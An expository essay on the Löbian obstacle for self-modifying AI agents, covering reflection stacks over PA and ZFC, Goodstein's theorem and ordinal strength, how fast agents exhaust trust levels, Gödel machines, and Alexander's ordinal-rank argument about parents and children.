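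Turing conjectured that local reflection would eventually yield every true statement of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman's 1962 paper *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* refuted this, but showed that uniform reflection, the soundness schema used in the stacks described here, does yield every such statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, every true sentence of arithmetic is proved by a stack built on PA at a notation for some ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues have since found much lower heights by allowing any computable ordering that PA can prove to be linear. For a true Π3 statement, for example, an ordering of length ω+1 is always enough.

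One of their proofs makes it clear why an agent cannot use the result. Given a sentence φ, it goes as follows:

1. Build a tree of all the ways in which one might try to refute φ, and arrange its branches in a single ordering, L. If φ is true, every attempt at refutation breaks off and L is a well-ordering. If φ is false, some attempt goes on for ever and L contains an infinite descent.
2. Show that PA together with induction along L proves φ.
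3. Show that a stack built along L, with one more element on top, proves induction along L.

The stack therefore proves φ. But none of the three steps assumes that φ is true, so the same recipe applied to a false sentence produces a stack that proves it, along an ordering that is not a well-ordering. To tell a good stack from a bad one, the agent would have to find out whether L is a well-ordering, which is equivalent to finding out whether φ is true. If φ is "this successor is safe", the agent must still find out whether the successor is safe.

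A valid notation of this sort would not lengthen the line either. A peculiar notation for ω+1 may give the agent a theory with many more theorems, but the line still goes from ω+1 to ω and then to some finite level.

The agent might instead look for a single path that picks out one notation for each computable ordinal, so that it would not have to choose a notation each time. Feferman showed that some such paths lead to every truth of arithmetic. But no path that does so can even be defined by a formula of the form "there is a set of numbers such that" followed by an arithmetical condition, and Walsh concludes that identifying one is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths. Other paths through all the computable ordinals achieve much less. According to *Consistency of formal systems*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Feferman and Clifford Spector found that one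 can add uniform reflection all the way along such a path and still miss some true Π1 statements.

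## What mathematical strength is lost at each step

A successor one level below its parent lacks the axioms the parent used to approve it, so it proves fewer theorems. Some of the missing theorems are unrelated to agents or trust. How large the loss looks depends on the measure used and on the base theory at the bottom of the stack.

### A theorem that PA proves only case by case

In 1944 the logician Reuben Goodstein described sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormously but always reach 0. Take any whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, then do the same for the exponents, and for their exponents. For example, 4 becomes 2², and 19 becomes 2^(2^2) + 2 + 1. To get the next number, change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result using powers of 3 in the same way, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on.

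The sequence from 3 is short: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 begins like this:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

This sequence takes more than 10^121,210,694 steps to reach 0. The last column, which has ω in place of the base, shows why it must get there. Changing the base from 5 to 6 does not change the ordinal, subtracting 1 lowers it, and ordinals cannot decrease forever. The column is like a line of successors in which a counter, here the base, limits the choice of a finite number at each limit ordinal.

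All these ordinals lie below ε₀, so each lies below some finite tower such as ω^(ω^ω). Formalizing the argument requires induction along the ordinals, the principle that if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all lower ones, then it holds of them all. PA can prove this for each tower separately. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (Frittaion, 2022) sketches the method, which goes back to the logician Gerhard Gentzen. PA proves induction along ω^α for one property from induction along α for a more complicated property, with more alternations of "for all" and "there is". Repeating this step gives a proof for a tower of any fixed height.

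For each particular Goodstein sequence, PA can therefore prove that it reaches 0. But larger starting numbers need taller towers, which need more complicated properties. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, a statement now called Goodstein's theorem. According to Rathjen's *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (2014), a shorter proof by Cichon compares rates of growth. The number of steps a sequence takes, as a function of its starting number, grows faster than any function that PA can prove to have a value for every input.

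PA does prove that Gentzen's recipe works for every height, and so it proves this:

> For every number m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0.

PA could not reach this conclusion by noting that a complete calculation of a sequence is itself a proof, because that would assume that every sequence can be calculated to its end. The proof now lacks only the step from "PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0" to "the sequence from m reaches 0". The soundness schema for PA provides this step when φ(x) is the formula "the sequence from x reaches 0". PA+1 has this instance of the schema as an axiom, so one more line completes the proof.

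Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used Goodstein's theorem as their example of what a successor loses, but they did not check the claim that one level is enough to prove it. A standard result from Kreisel and Lévy's *Reflection principles and their use for establishing the complexity of axiomatic systems* (1968) settles the matter. As Frittaion states it, adding the soundness schema for PA is equivalent to adding induction along ε₀ for every arithmetical property. Gentzen's recipe derives the induction from the schema. To derive the schema from the induction, one converts a PA proof into an infinite proof without detours, so that every formula in it is part of the conclusion. The height of this proof is an ordinal below ε₀, and induction on the height shows that each line is true.

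The difference can affect what an agent may do. Suppose a program locks a door, works out the Goodstein sequence from whatever number a visitor types in, and unlocks the door when the sequence reaches 0. If the goal is that the door eventually opens again, an agent in PA+1 can approve the program before anyone has typed anything. An agent in PA has to wait until it knows the number. (A visitor who types 4 will not live to see the door open.)

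Kirby and Paris gave a second example, a game in which Hercules fights a hydra. The hydra is a tree whose tips are its heads, and Hercules cuts off one head at a time. If the head grew directly from the root, nothing grows back. Otherwise, at step n, the hydra grows n new copies of what is left of the branch that held the head, all from the node just below that branch. Hercules wins whatever he does, again because each step lowers an ordinal below ε₀. For instance, a branch with two heads has the ordinal ω². If he cuts one off at step 10, he faces eleven branches with one head each, and their combined ordinal is ω·11, which is less than ω². PA cannot prove that Hercules always wins, but PA+1 can, by induction along ε₀.

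Logicians could have had such an example much earlier. Rathjen recounts that Goodstein's original manuscript claimed that number theory could not prove his theorem. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that Goodstein's version allowed the base to grow in any way, and that PA cannot express a statement about all such sequences. Goodstein removed the claim. It would have been correct if he had limited the theorem to bases that grow by a simple computable rule. The first mathematical examples of theorems that PA cannot prove appeared only in 1977.

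### What one step costs in ordinals

Goodstein's theorem is one statement that PA cannot prove. Logicians also measure the strength of a whole theory by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which is the least ordinal greater than the length of every ordering that a simple program can compute and the theory can prove well-ordered. PA has no variables for sets of numbers, so it cannot fully express that an ordering is well-ordered. One solution is to add a letter that stands for an arbitrary set, with no special axioms about it.

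The proof-theoretic ordinal of PA is ε₀. Pakhomov and Walsh (2021), in *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations*, explain how this follows from Gentzen's work. Gentzen proved the consistency of PA by elementary means plus induction along ε₀. PA proves that every ordinal below ε₀ is well-ordered, but it cannot prove this of ε₀ itself, because it could then repeat Gentzen's argument and prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

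The next ε-number after ε₀ is ε₁, the limit of ε₀+1, ω^(ε₀+1), ω^(ω^(ε₀+1)) and so on. A theory that has induction along ε₀ can use Gentzen's method to prove induction along each ordinal in this sequence, but it cannot prove in a single statement that induction holds along all of them. Adding another soundness level lets it prove that statement. By a general form of Kreisel and Lévy's result, which Frittaion also gives, each level extends induction to the next ε-number, so PA+1 has induction along ε₀ and PA+2 has it along ε₁.

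Pakhomov and Walsh proved a theorem of this kind for any number of levels in their 2018 paper. Their base theory, ACA₀, has variables for sets of numbers and an axiom for each arithmetical formula, stating that the numbers satisfying the formula make up a set. ACA₀ proves the same purely arithmetical theorems as PA. The soundness principle they add is a strong one, since it covers statements that begin "for every set of numbers" and continue with an arithmetical condition. "This ordering is a well-ordering" is such a statement. They showed that α rounds of this principle over ACA₀ give a theory with the proof-theoretic ordinal ε_α:

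| Rounds of soundness | Proof-theoretic ordinal |
|---|---|
| 0 | ε₀ |
| 1 | ε₁ |
| 7 | ε₇ |
| ω | ε_ω |
| ω+1 | ε_(ω+1) |

One step down from level α+1 to level α lowers the ordinal from ε_(α+1) to ε_α. The successor can no longer prove that ε_α is well-ordered, or anything that depends on that. A step down from ω loses more, and how much more depends on the level the agent chooses for its successor. If it chooses level 7, the ordinal falls from ε_ω to ε₇. If it chooses level 1,000,000, the ordinal falls only to ε_1,000,000.

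An agent that moves from PA+1 to PA can still run every program it ran before, but for some of them it can no longer prove that they always finish. This follows from a general theorem in Rathjen's *The Realm of Ordinal Analysis* about theories that consist of PA plus induction along a range of ordinals. Such a theory can prove that a function has a value for every input exactly when a program can compute the function by calling itself repeatedly, with each call lowering an ordinal in that range. PA+1 covers the ordinals below ε₁, while PA covers only those below ε₀.

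### Smaller steps that add only consistency

A designer could build a stack from weaker axioms by adding only Con(T) at each level. That is enough for a parent whose goal is that something never happens.

No strength is lost at such levels by the usual measure, the proof-theoretic ordinal. Rathjen proves that, for a wide class of theories, the ordinal stays the same when we add a true statement of the form "there is a set of numbers X such that A(X)", where A is an arithmetical condition. He attributes this result mainly to Georg Kreisel. Con(T) counts as such a statement because the condition need not mention X. PA and PA + Con(PA) therefore both have the ordinal ε₀, although the second theory is stronger.

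This does not yet show that soundness levels add more strength. A soundness schema that covers only arithmetical formulas also adds only true arithmetical sentences, which leave the usual ordinal of a theory such as ACA₀ unchanged. The ordinals in the table rise because Pakhomov and Walsh's principle covers statements about all sets of numbers.

It is fairer to compare theories by their provably total functions, the functions computed by programs that the theory proves stop on every input. Freund (2020), in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength*, recalls that adding true Π1 sentences to a theory never gives it more of these functions. Suppose PA + Con(PA) proves that a certain program stops on every input. We can alter the program so that it also searches for a contradiction in PA and stops if it finds one. PA proves that the altered program always stops, because either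 PA is consistent and the original program stops, or the search succeeds. Since PA is in fact consistent, the altered program computes the same function as the original, so that function was already provably total in PA.

The same argument works for any number of consistency levels, finite or infinite. Since the length of a Goodstein sequence grows faster than every function that PA can prove total, no stack of consistency levels on PA proves Goodstein's theorem, but a single soundness level does.

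A single soundness level also contains infinitely many consistency levels. PA+1 proves Con(PA). If PA + Con(PA) were inconsistent, PA would prove that Con(PA) is false, and by the soundness schema Con(PA) would be false, contradicting what PA+1 proves. PA+1 therefore proves that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and the same argument works for the next consistency level and each one after it. A designer who needs only "never" guarantees could get many more generations from the same axioms.

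Other measures do change when a theory loses a consistency level. One, due to the logician Lev Beklemishev and described in Walsh (2020), *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, counts how many consistency levels must be added to a weak theory of arithmetic before it proves the same Π1 theorems as a given theory. The count is ε₀ for PA and ε₀·2 for PA + Con(PA). By this measure, an agent that steps down from PA + Con(PA) to PA loses as many consistency levels as it keeps.

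Still smaller steps are possible. *Slow Reflection* (Freund, 2017) studies weakened, "slow" versions of consistency and soundness, and shows that exactly ε₀ stages of slow consistency fit between PA and PA + Con(PA). Its results also show that two reasonable measures can give different answers about which theory is stronger. Adding slow soundness to PA lets it prove that a new function has a value for every input, which adding Con(PA) does not, so slow soundness adds more by that measure. But PA + Con(PA) is stronger when theories are compared by whether one can prove the other consistent, because it proves the consistency of PA with slow soundness.

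### The base theory as a floor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the loss of strength substantive, and for a stack built on PA they have a good case. The last step down loses Goodstein's theorem, and no theory in such a stack proves certain other ordinary theorems about finite objects. For example, Kruskal's theorem implies that any infinite sequence of finite trees includes one that fits inside a later one. Harvey Friedman found a version about finite sequences, in which the trees may grow only slowly. The theory ATR₀, whose proof-theoretic ordinal is Γ₀, does not prove this version. Since ε_α is below Γ₀ whenever α is, no stack of soundness levels on PA with a height below Γ₀ proves it either.

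ZFC proves both Friedman's version and Goodstein's theorem with no added levels. The choice of base therefore matters far more to an agent's mathematics than the number of levels above it. Every theory in a stack includes the axioms of the base, so a line of successors that starts at ZFC+7 never becomes weaker than ZFC.

Very little of what mathematicians ordinarily prove needs more than ZFC. Rathjen observes that most of ordinary mathematics fits easily into a fragment of second-order arithmetic, a theory about numbers and sets of numbers that is much weaker than ZFC. Freund likewise notes that a substantial part of contemporary mathematics needs only rather weak axioms. When Freund wrote, the search for natural arithmetical statements that go beyond ZFC had produced little. Friedman had presented some Π1 examples but had not published them in final form. The continuum hypothesis, the best-known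 question that ZFC leaves open, remains undecided at every finite level above ZFC.

An agent that goes from ZFC+7 to ZFC mostly loses knowledge about ZFC itself, such as that it is consistent and that its theorems about numbers are true. In a stack built on ZFC, the agent therefore mainly loses the ability to approve successors, or to rely on any other system that acts on ZFC proofs the agent has not seen. The word "substantive" describes that loss better than it describes any loss of mathematics, although what mathematicians have needed so far is an imperfect guide to what a much more capable agent would need.

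Such an agent can still approve a successor after it runs out of levels above ZFC. ZFC proves that the fragment Rathjen describes is sound, and that a new stack built on that fragment is sound up to any ordinal ZFC can prove well-ordered. The agent can therefore approve a successor high up in this second stack. That successor gives up much of set theory but keeps most ordinary mathematics, and it can approve successors of its own.

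A strong theory has a very large range of weaker theories below it. Pakhomov and Walsh give each suitably sound theory a rank, which is the least ordinal above the ranks of all the theories it proves sound in their strong sense. For every such theory that contains a modest extension of ACA₀, the rank equals the theory's proof-theoretic ordinal. When Walsh wrote in 2020, nobody had calculated that ordinal for ZFC, or even for full second-order arithmetic.

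## Whether a limited number of self-modifications is good enough

A designer can specify a stack of 10^100 levels above ZFC in a few lines, and an agent that descends it keeps ordinary mathematics at every level. The researchers who described such stacks were still dissatisfied with them, partly because an agent might run out of levels while it still has work to do. It also seemed wrong to them in principle that a good reasoner can vouch only for reasoners weaker than itself, and adding levels does not change that.

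### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask for

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compare the stack to a telomere, the cap on the end of a chromosome that gets shorter as cells divide, until they can no longer divide. Each offspring likewise starts with fewer levels than its parent. They would prefer a line of successors in which every agent trusts at least some chosen theory, such as PA, however long the line becomes. A finite stack on PA doesn't achieve this, because the last agent still reasons in PA but can no longer appeal to PA's soundness to approve successors that also reason in it.

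Their paper makes three other demands, which Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, illustrates with a machine that may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A:

- The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine ought to be able to act on the report. Instead it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it knows what the check will show.
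- The machine has a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long. It ought to be able to act without writing out the long proof.
- The machine has proved that, for every number n, it can prove φ(n). It ought to be able to conclude that φ(n) holds for every n. An agent that reasons in PA is in this position with Goodstein's theorem.

A small change to the rule of action solves the problems of the assistant and the long proof. The machine may act on a proof that A is provable, as well as on a proof of A. This uses up no levels, but Weaver gives a case it does not cover. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. It then may not act, even though a proof of either half would permit the action.

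No consistent theory of the usual kind can fully meet the requirement on φ(n). Weaver proves this with an argument that appears in Feferman's 1962 paper. Let T be a consistent theory that contains PA, and let φ(g) be the formula "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

1. T proves that every φ(g) is provable in T. If g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation confirms this, and T can reproduce the calculation. If g does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(g).
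2. If T met the demand, it would go on to prove that φ(g) holds for every g.
3. That statement is Con(T), which T cannot prove.

A stack comes fairly close to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted here. If an agent in T(n+1) has proved "for every m, T(n) proves φ(m)", it can use the soundness schema for T(n) to conclude that φ(m) holds for every m. It cannot always do this with proofs in its own theory, but neither can any other agent whose theory is consistent, contains PA and has axioms that a program can list. This limitation is therefore no reason to reject the stack in particular. The telomere comparison is a better reason, because in some other constructions trust never falls below a chosen theory, though these have peculiarities of their own.

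### How fast an agent could use up its levels

Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that does nothing as rewriting itself into an identical agent, so it can use up a level at every time step.

For example, opening a valve at six o'clock protects the plants only if the greenhouse program later makes sensible decisions about the valve. If the program justifies the opening by trusting those later decisions, it uses one level. Doing this once a minute through a 150-day winter would use 216,000 levels, even though nobody had improved the program.

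The table gives the time before the levels run out if every decision uses one.

| Levels at the start | One decision a minute | One a second | A billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 minutes | 7 seconds | 7 billionths of a second |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 11.6 days | a thousandth of a second |
| 10^12 | 1.9 million years | 32,000 years | 17 minutes |
| 10^100 | 2 × 10^94 years | 3 × 10^92 years | 3 × 10^83 years |

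So even a trillion levels could be too few for a fast agent, but 10^100 would be enough at any speed that physics allows. Even if the agent made a decision every Planck time (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, the shortest interval physicists usually consider meaningful), the levels would last more than 10^49 years.

The table also assumes the worst case, but an agent uses no level when it follows its fallback policy or can check the full effect of an action directly.

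A designer who wanted to be certain of having enough levels could choose a much taller stack. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* cites an estimate that the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information. A machine with N bits has 2^N possible states, so if it runs without randomness or outside interference, it can take at most 2^N steps before it returns to an earlier state and repeats itself. A stack of 2^(10^120) levels would therefore cover every step that such a machine could take before repeating itself. That number has too many digits to write out, but its formula is short, and the agent could count the levels it had used instead of those it had left.

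Hibbard draws a different conclusion from the same estimate. He proposes that agents do without infinite sets and reason in a theory that is consistent and complete, meaning that it proves or disproves every sentence in its language. Gödel proved that no consistent theory with listable axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic is complete. A theory like Hibbard's must therefore lack some of the arithmetic that the usual account of proofs relies on.

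### Gödel machines

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a similar self-improving program, the Gödel machine. One part searches for proofs while the rest works on the task, and the program rewrites itself only when it has proved that this is better than continuing as it is. Continuing includes the possibility of finding a better rewrite later. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show why this matters with a program that would save 1,000 people, let everyone else die and never improve again. Switching to this program may be better than never switching, but could be much worse than waiting.

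A Gödel machine cannot prove that another Gödel machine with the same theory is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares remark that it could accept only rewrites into machines with weaker theories, but that this "seems undesirable". They do not say why, but one likely reason is that a Gödel machine is meant to keep improving itself indefinitely, and each rewrite would leave it with a weaker theory for justifying the next.

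A tall stack would make the decline very slow, but it would not remove a second difficulty that Fallenstein and Soares describe. The machine cannot prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than staying the same, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept any policy its search happened to suggest, and that policy could by luck be the best possible.

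A machine that works in T(7) also has this problem if its alternative is to stay in T(7). The designer could make the alternative a move to T(6), which T(7) proves consistent, but then doing nothing would use up a level each time. The agents in Fallenstein and Soares's model avoid this problem because they only have to prove that an action is at least as good as a fallback, which can be a simple policy that involves no proofs.

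### Leaving the proof checker alone

An agent could use fewer levels by changing less of itself. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) asked why successors would use a different theory at all. The commenter argued that an AI would want to improve how it finds proofs, which is the hard part, and could keep checking them against the same axioms.

A limited number of self-modifications works well for an agent with a suggester and a checker. If the suggester can affect the world only through actions that the checker has approved, the designers can let the agent replace its suggester without a proof, because they have already decided to trust the checker whatever proofs it receives. The agent would then need levels only for changing the checker or building independent agents. If it rewrote its search code a thousand times a day but its checker only once in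 ten years, seven levels would last seventy years.

Weaver suggests a similar restriction. The second agent may only think and report its theorems to the first agent, which is the only one allowed to act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean a rule about which parts of its code it may rewrite. Weaver finds the problem much harder if the second agent must be free to act.

The restriction also has a drawback. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving system may eventually have reason to adopt a very different structure, for example one spread over many computers with no single part acting as the agent, and a permanent checker may not fit such a structure. A fixed checker also doesn't stop the greenhouse program from using levels, because the program relies on its own later decisions even when its code doesn't change. A designer would still want a tall stack for those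 decisions.

### A billion changes without a failure

Much of the argument about whether an agent needs such proofs concerned very long sequences of rewrites. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein said that an AI should still have the same goals after billions of rewrites. If the risk of failure at each rewrite were below one in 100 billion, the chance of success over a billion rewrites would be at least 99 per cent.

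Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that mathematical logic was the right tool. Muehlhauser quotes him suggesting a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Suppose an agent keeps an accurate running estimate of its chance of eventual failure, and the estimate does not rise on average from one change to the next. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, the chance that it ever reaches 10 per cent is at most 1 per cent, however many changes the agent makes. Fallenstein accepted that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but thought the agent would still need extreme confidence at most of them. Experiments could not provide that confidence, because nobody can test what an AI will do once it is far more capable and has spread through the solar system.

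In an online exchange with Steinhardt, Fallenstein imagined a computer simulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes, using careful but ordinary human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the simulation to end up with very different values, stop working, or realize that it could not be confident enough and give up the plan.

Steinhardt responded that an agent can choose modifications that are easy to verify. It could sort the situations it might meet into a finite number of groups, list every possible move from one group to another, and check the list mechanically, which uses no levels. Fallenstein replied that the designers of the first AI cannot check the millionth AI this way, since it will use principles they do not understand, and that they can only argue that each AI builds safe successors because its predecessor made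 sure it would. Steinhardt then said that the thought experiment did not capture their disagreement. His main objection was that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, and that the concrete examples he knew from AI and program verification suggested otherwise.

Neither side's argument makes a large limit on self-modifications seem too low. A stack can easily have a billion levels, and proofs from true axioms add no new risk each time the agent rewrites itself. If Steinhardt is right that direct checks can often replace general trust, the agent needs even fewer levels.

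### An agent that reads its own code

The objection of principle is that an agent may replace itself with a weaker one, again and again, without ever finding a mistake in its reasoning. An agent in T(7) can read in its own code that it acts only on proofs in T(7). It cannot prove that such proofs are reliable, but it can prove that proofs in T(6) are. If it prefers designs whose proofs it can show to be reliable, it will replace itself with an otherwise identical agent in T(6). That agent will then replace itself with one in T(5), and so on down to the base theory.

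A commenter under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described the same weakening in an agent that checks proofs in PA but gives some probability to PA being wrong. It might cut its axioms down to a smaller theory that PA can verify, then have the same doubt about that theory. Another commenter saw no reason for the agent to switch, because if it doubts PA, it should also doubt PA's proof that the smaller theory is sound. If it believes that proof, it should believe whatever else PA proves, including everything the smaller theory proves.

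The first commenter answered that doubting a source of beliefs is different from no longer using it. Suppose a machine acts on the output of a box, and the output is that the box is unreliable and a different box would be better. The machine will switch boxes because it is still following the first one.

Which commenter is right about a particular agent depends on that agent's rule of action. Fallenstein and Soares's rule allows an agent to move down a level but does not require it to. An agent whose rule gives no value to anything it cannot prove might accept ten dollars to shut itself down, because it can prove the value of the money but not of its own future decisions. A designer can avoid such rules, but the agent will still be able to certify a weaker version of itself but not its current version, although both are sound if the base theory is.

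### Weaver's argument about what a rational agent accepts

In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, Weaver gives a general reason to think that a rational agent should not be limited in this way. Suppose we can show that a rational person would accept every statement in some set. That person should be able to see this too, and accept the whole set at once. They could then go beyond it, for example by asserting that the set is consistent, so the set did not contain everything they would accept.

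Weaver was writing about predicativism, the view that mathematicians may use only sets that they can build up from the natural numbers. Feferman and Kurt Schütte had each concluded that a predicativist can prove every ordinal below Γ₀ well-ordered, but not Γ₀. The proofs follow a sequence of ordinals whose limit is Γ₀, and essentially the same argument leads from each ordinal to the next. Weaver thinks that anyone who understands that argument and induction should conclude that every ordinal in the sequence is well-ordered, and therefore that Γ₀ is too.

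Kreisel proposed that once a predicativist has proved that an ordinal notation is valid, they may rely on the theory at that notation. Weaver asks why someone who would make this inference in every particular case should reject the general rule that if a notation is valid, everything its theory proves is true. Kreisel answered that the general rule involves the concept of a predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that each particular inference involves that concept just as much.

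An agent at T+ω accepts that each finite level is sound, as is clear from its axioms, so by Weaver's argument it should accept that they are all sound. But T+ω cannot prove this as a single statement.

Weaver lists several ways someone might escape the argument. A finitist, who does not accept infinite sets, might reject the set of statements. The person's language might be unable to express the set's consistency. Some special limitation in their beliefs might keep them from grasping the whole set at once. Or they might see that each statement has a proof they would accept, and still be unable to accept all the statements. Weaver finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would have this last effect.

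An agent with a fixed list of axioms, however, cannot avoid that last situation, even if none of its beliefs are strange. Weaver's own 2013 proof shows that every consistent theory with listable axioms that contains PA is in that situation for at least one formula. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that a rational agent would not keep to one fixed list, but it gives the agent no way to trust the list it is currently using. An agent that reflects on T+ω and moves up to T+(ω+1) can then prove that T+ω is sound, but not that T+(ω+1) is.

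### New axioms from outside

People seem able to move up the stack, since those who accept PA usually also accept that PA is sound. An agent's designers could therefore supply new levels whenever it was running out. A commenter under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proposed that the AI do something similar for itself by searching for contradictions in a theory and trusting the theory more as the search kept failing, as people do. Another participant objected that, under the method of assigning probabilities he had in mind, some chance of inconsistency would remain after any amount of testing.

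An agent that follows the usual rule could not approve the new axioms, because it can vouch only for theories lower in the stack. The designers would have to install the new levels themselves or give the agent a separate rule for accepting them. They would have little practical reason to do this, since they could have given the agent 10^100 levels at the start.

Outside axioms are more useful when the agent needs stronger mathematics than its theory provides. They do not answer the objection of principle, because the designers must judge for themselves that the stronger theory is sound, and Weaver asks why the agent cannot make the same judgement.

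### What the researchers expected of the problem

When the 2013 paper came out, Yudkowsky told readers not to take it as a claim that the Löbian obstacle would block AI, or as a design for a real system. He compared the work to describing a program that would play perfect chess given unlimited computing power. That description falls far short of Deep Blue, but someone who cannot give it has not understood chess.

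Fallenstein took a similar view in the interview with Muehlhauser, calling an agent that acts only on proofs a toy model. A practical AI would reason with probabilities about most things and use proofs for its own code. Fallenstein still expected such a system to face some form of the obstacle, because other limits on self-reference, such as Tarski's theorem, have counterparts in simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning.

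Engineers have since built self-modifying programs without solving the problem. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this kind chose which versions to develop further by their scores on software engineering tests.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were right not to predict that the obstacle would stop AI. A designer who did want an agent that acts on proofs could give it more levels than it would ever use. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were dissatisfied with the stack because they wanted to know how an agent could coherently rely on reasoning as strong as its own, and in a stack each agent can rely only on weaker reasoning.

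## The case that every line of trust must end

Every line of successors in a stack ends because each agent can trust only theories below its own. Two theorems show that no other arrangement of theories that a program can write out lets a line go on forever either, if parents trust their successors on a wide enough range of statements.

### Programs that print programs of the same kind

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, starts from the thought that a machine able to design machines like itself should design ones that can do the same. To capture this, Alexander defines ordinal notations as the smallest set of programs that obeys one rule:

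> A program belongs to the set exactly when everything it prints belongs to the set.

A program that stops without printing anything is a notation, because it prints nothing that could break the rule, and the other notations are built up from it. Each notation stands for the least ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the notations it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
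| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | End | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | Print('End') | 2 |
| A loop that prints End, then keeps wrapping the last result in another Print | notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω |
| A program that prints that loop | the loop | ω+1 |
| The same kind of loop, starting from the notation for ω | notations for ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on | ω·2 |

A program that prints only itself is not a notation. Adding it to the set would not break the rule, but the smallest set that satisfies the rule does not contain it. No program can print all the notations and nothing else, because it would then be a notation itself and would have to appear in its own output.

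### Why a parent outranks a child it understands

An agent is truthful if everything it knows is true. Alexander gives each truthful agent a rank, the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every program the agent knows to be a notation. If an agent recognizes the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on but nothing higher, its rank is ω. The rank resembles the proof-theoretic ordinal of a theory. Alexander presents it as a measure of one type of intelligence, but says "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

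Suppose a truthful parent builds a truthful child, and knows both the child's code and that the child is truthful. Alexander proves that the parent has the higher rank:

1. Imagine ordering the child to spend eternity listing the programs that it knows to be notations. The parent can write a program, P, that prints this list, by pasting the child's code into a simulator.
2. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that P prints only notations. By the rule, P is then a notation too, and the parent knows this.
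3. P's ordinal is the least one greater than every ordinal on the child's list, which is the child's rank.
4. The parent therefore knows a notation for the child's rank, so its own rank is higher.

The parent never has to run P, which could take far too long. It only has to reason about what P would print.

If every agent in an endless line knew its child's code and knew that the child was truthful, their ranks would form an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. The proof does not require a stack of theories, and it holds even if the child's axioms look nothing like the parent's. It also covers an agent that rewrites itself and a parent that picks a child at random from a finite list. In the random case, the parent must know that every candidate is truthful, so its rank is higher than any of theirs.

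An agent can print a copy of itself, but if it also knew that the copy was truthful, it would have to outrank itself, which is impossible. Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* credits William Reinhardt with proving in 1985 that an ideal machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. In *Self-referential theories* (2020), Alexander recalls Timothy Carlson's proof that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and has some code, provided it does not know which code. Alexander had also shown that a truthful machine can know its exact code if it does not have to know that it is truthful.

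The theorem applies to idealized agents that know every logical consequence of what they know, and whose knowledge can all be listed by a program. They must also know that a program which prints only notations is itself a notation. They do not need addition or multiplication, so, as Alexander points out, the result does not depend on self-referring sentences like Gödel's.

The most demanding assumption is that the parent knows its child is truthful. Without it, building a child of higher rank is easy. An agent that knows its own code can write a program that reasons from the agent's axioms plus the statement that the agent is truthful. This child knows its parent's code and truthfulness, so by the theorem it outranks the parent, but the parent cannot know that the child is truthful. Alexander treats the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more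 intelligent machines, but it is evidence only about machines that are required to know their designs are truthful. Even then, as Alexander grants, a child of lower rank could be much faster than its parent and better at practical problems.

### Children with two parents

The Knight-Darwin Law, a biological principle named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin, holds that no endless line of organisms exists in which each is the only parent of the next. Darwin noticed that even plants that seem to fertilize only themselves occasionally cross with others.

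Alexander suggests that something similar holds for artificial agents. Suppose two agents each write part of a child's code and hide that part from the other. Neither knows the whole code, so the theorem does not place the child below either of them. If the two trust each other, both may still trust the child.

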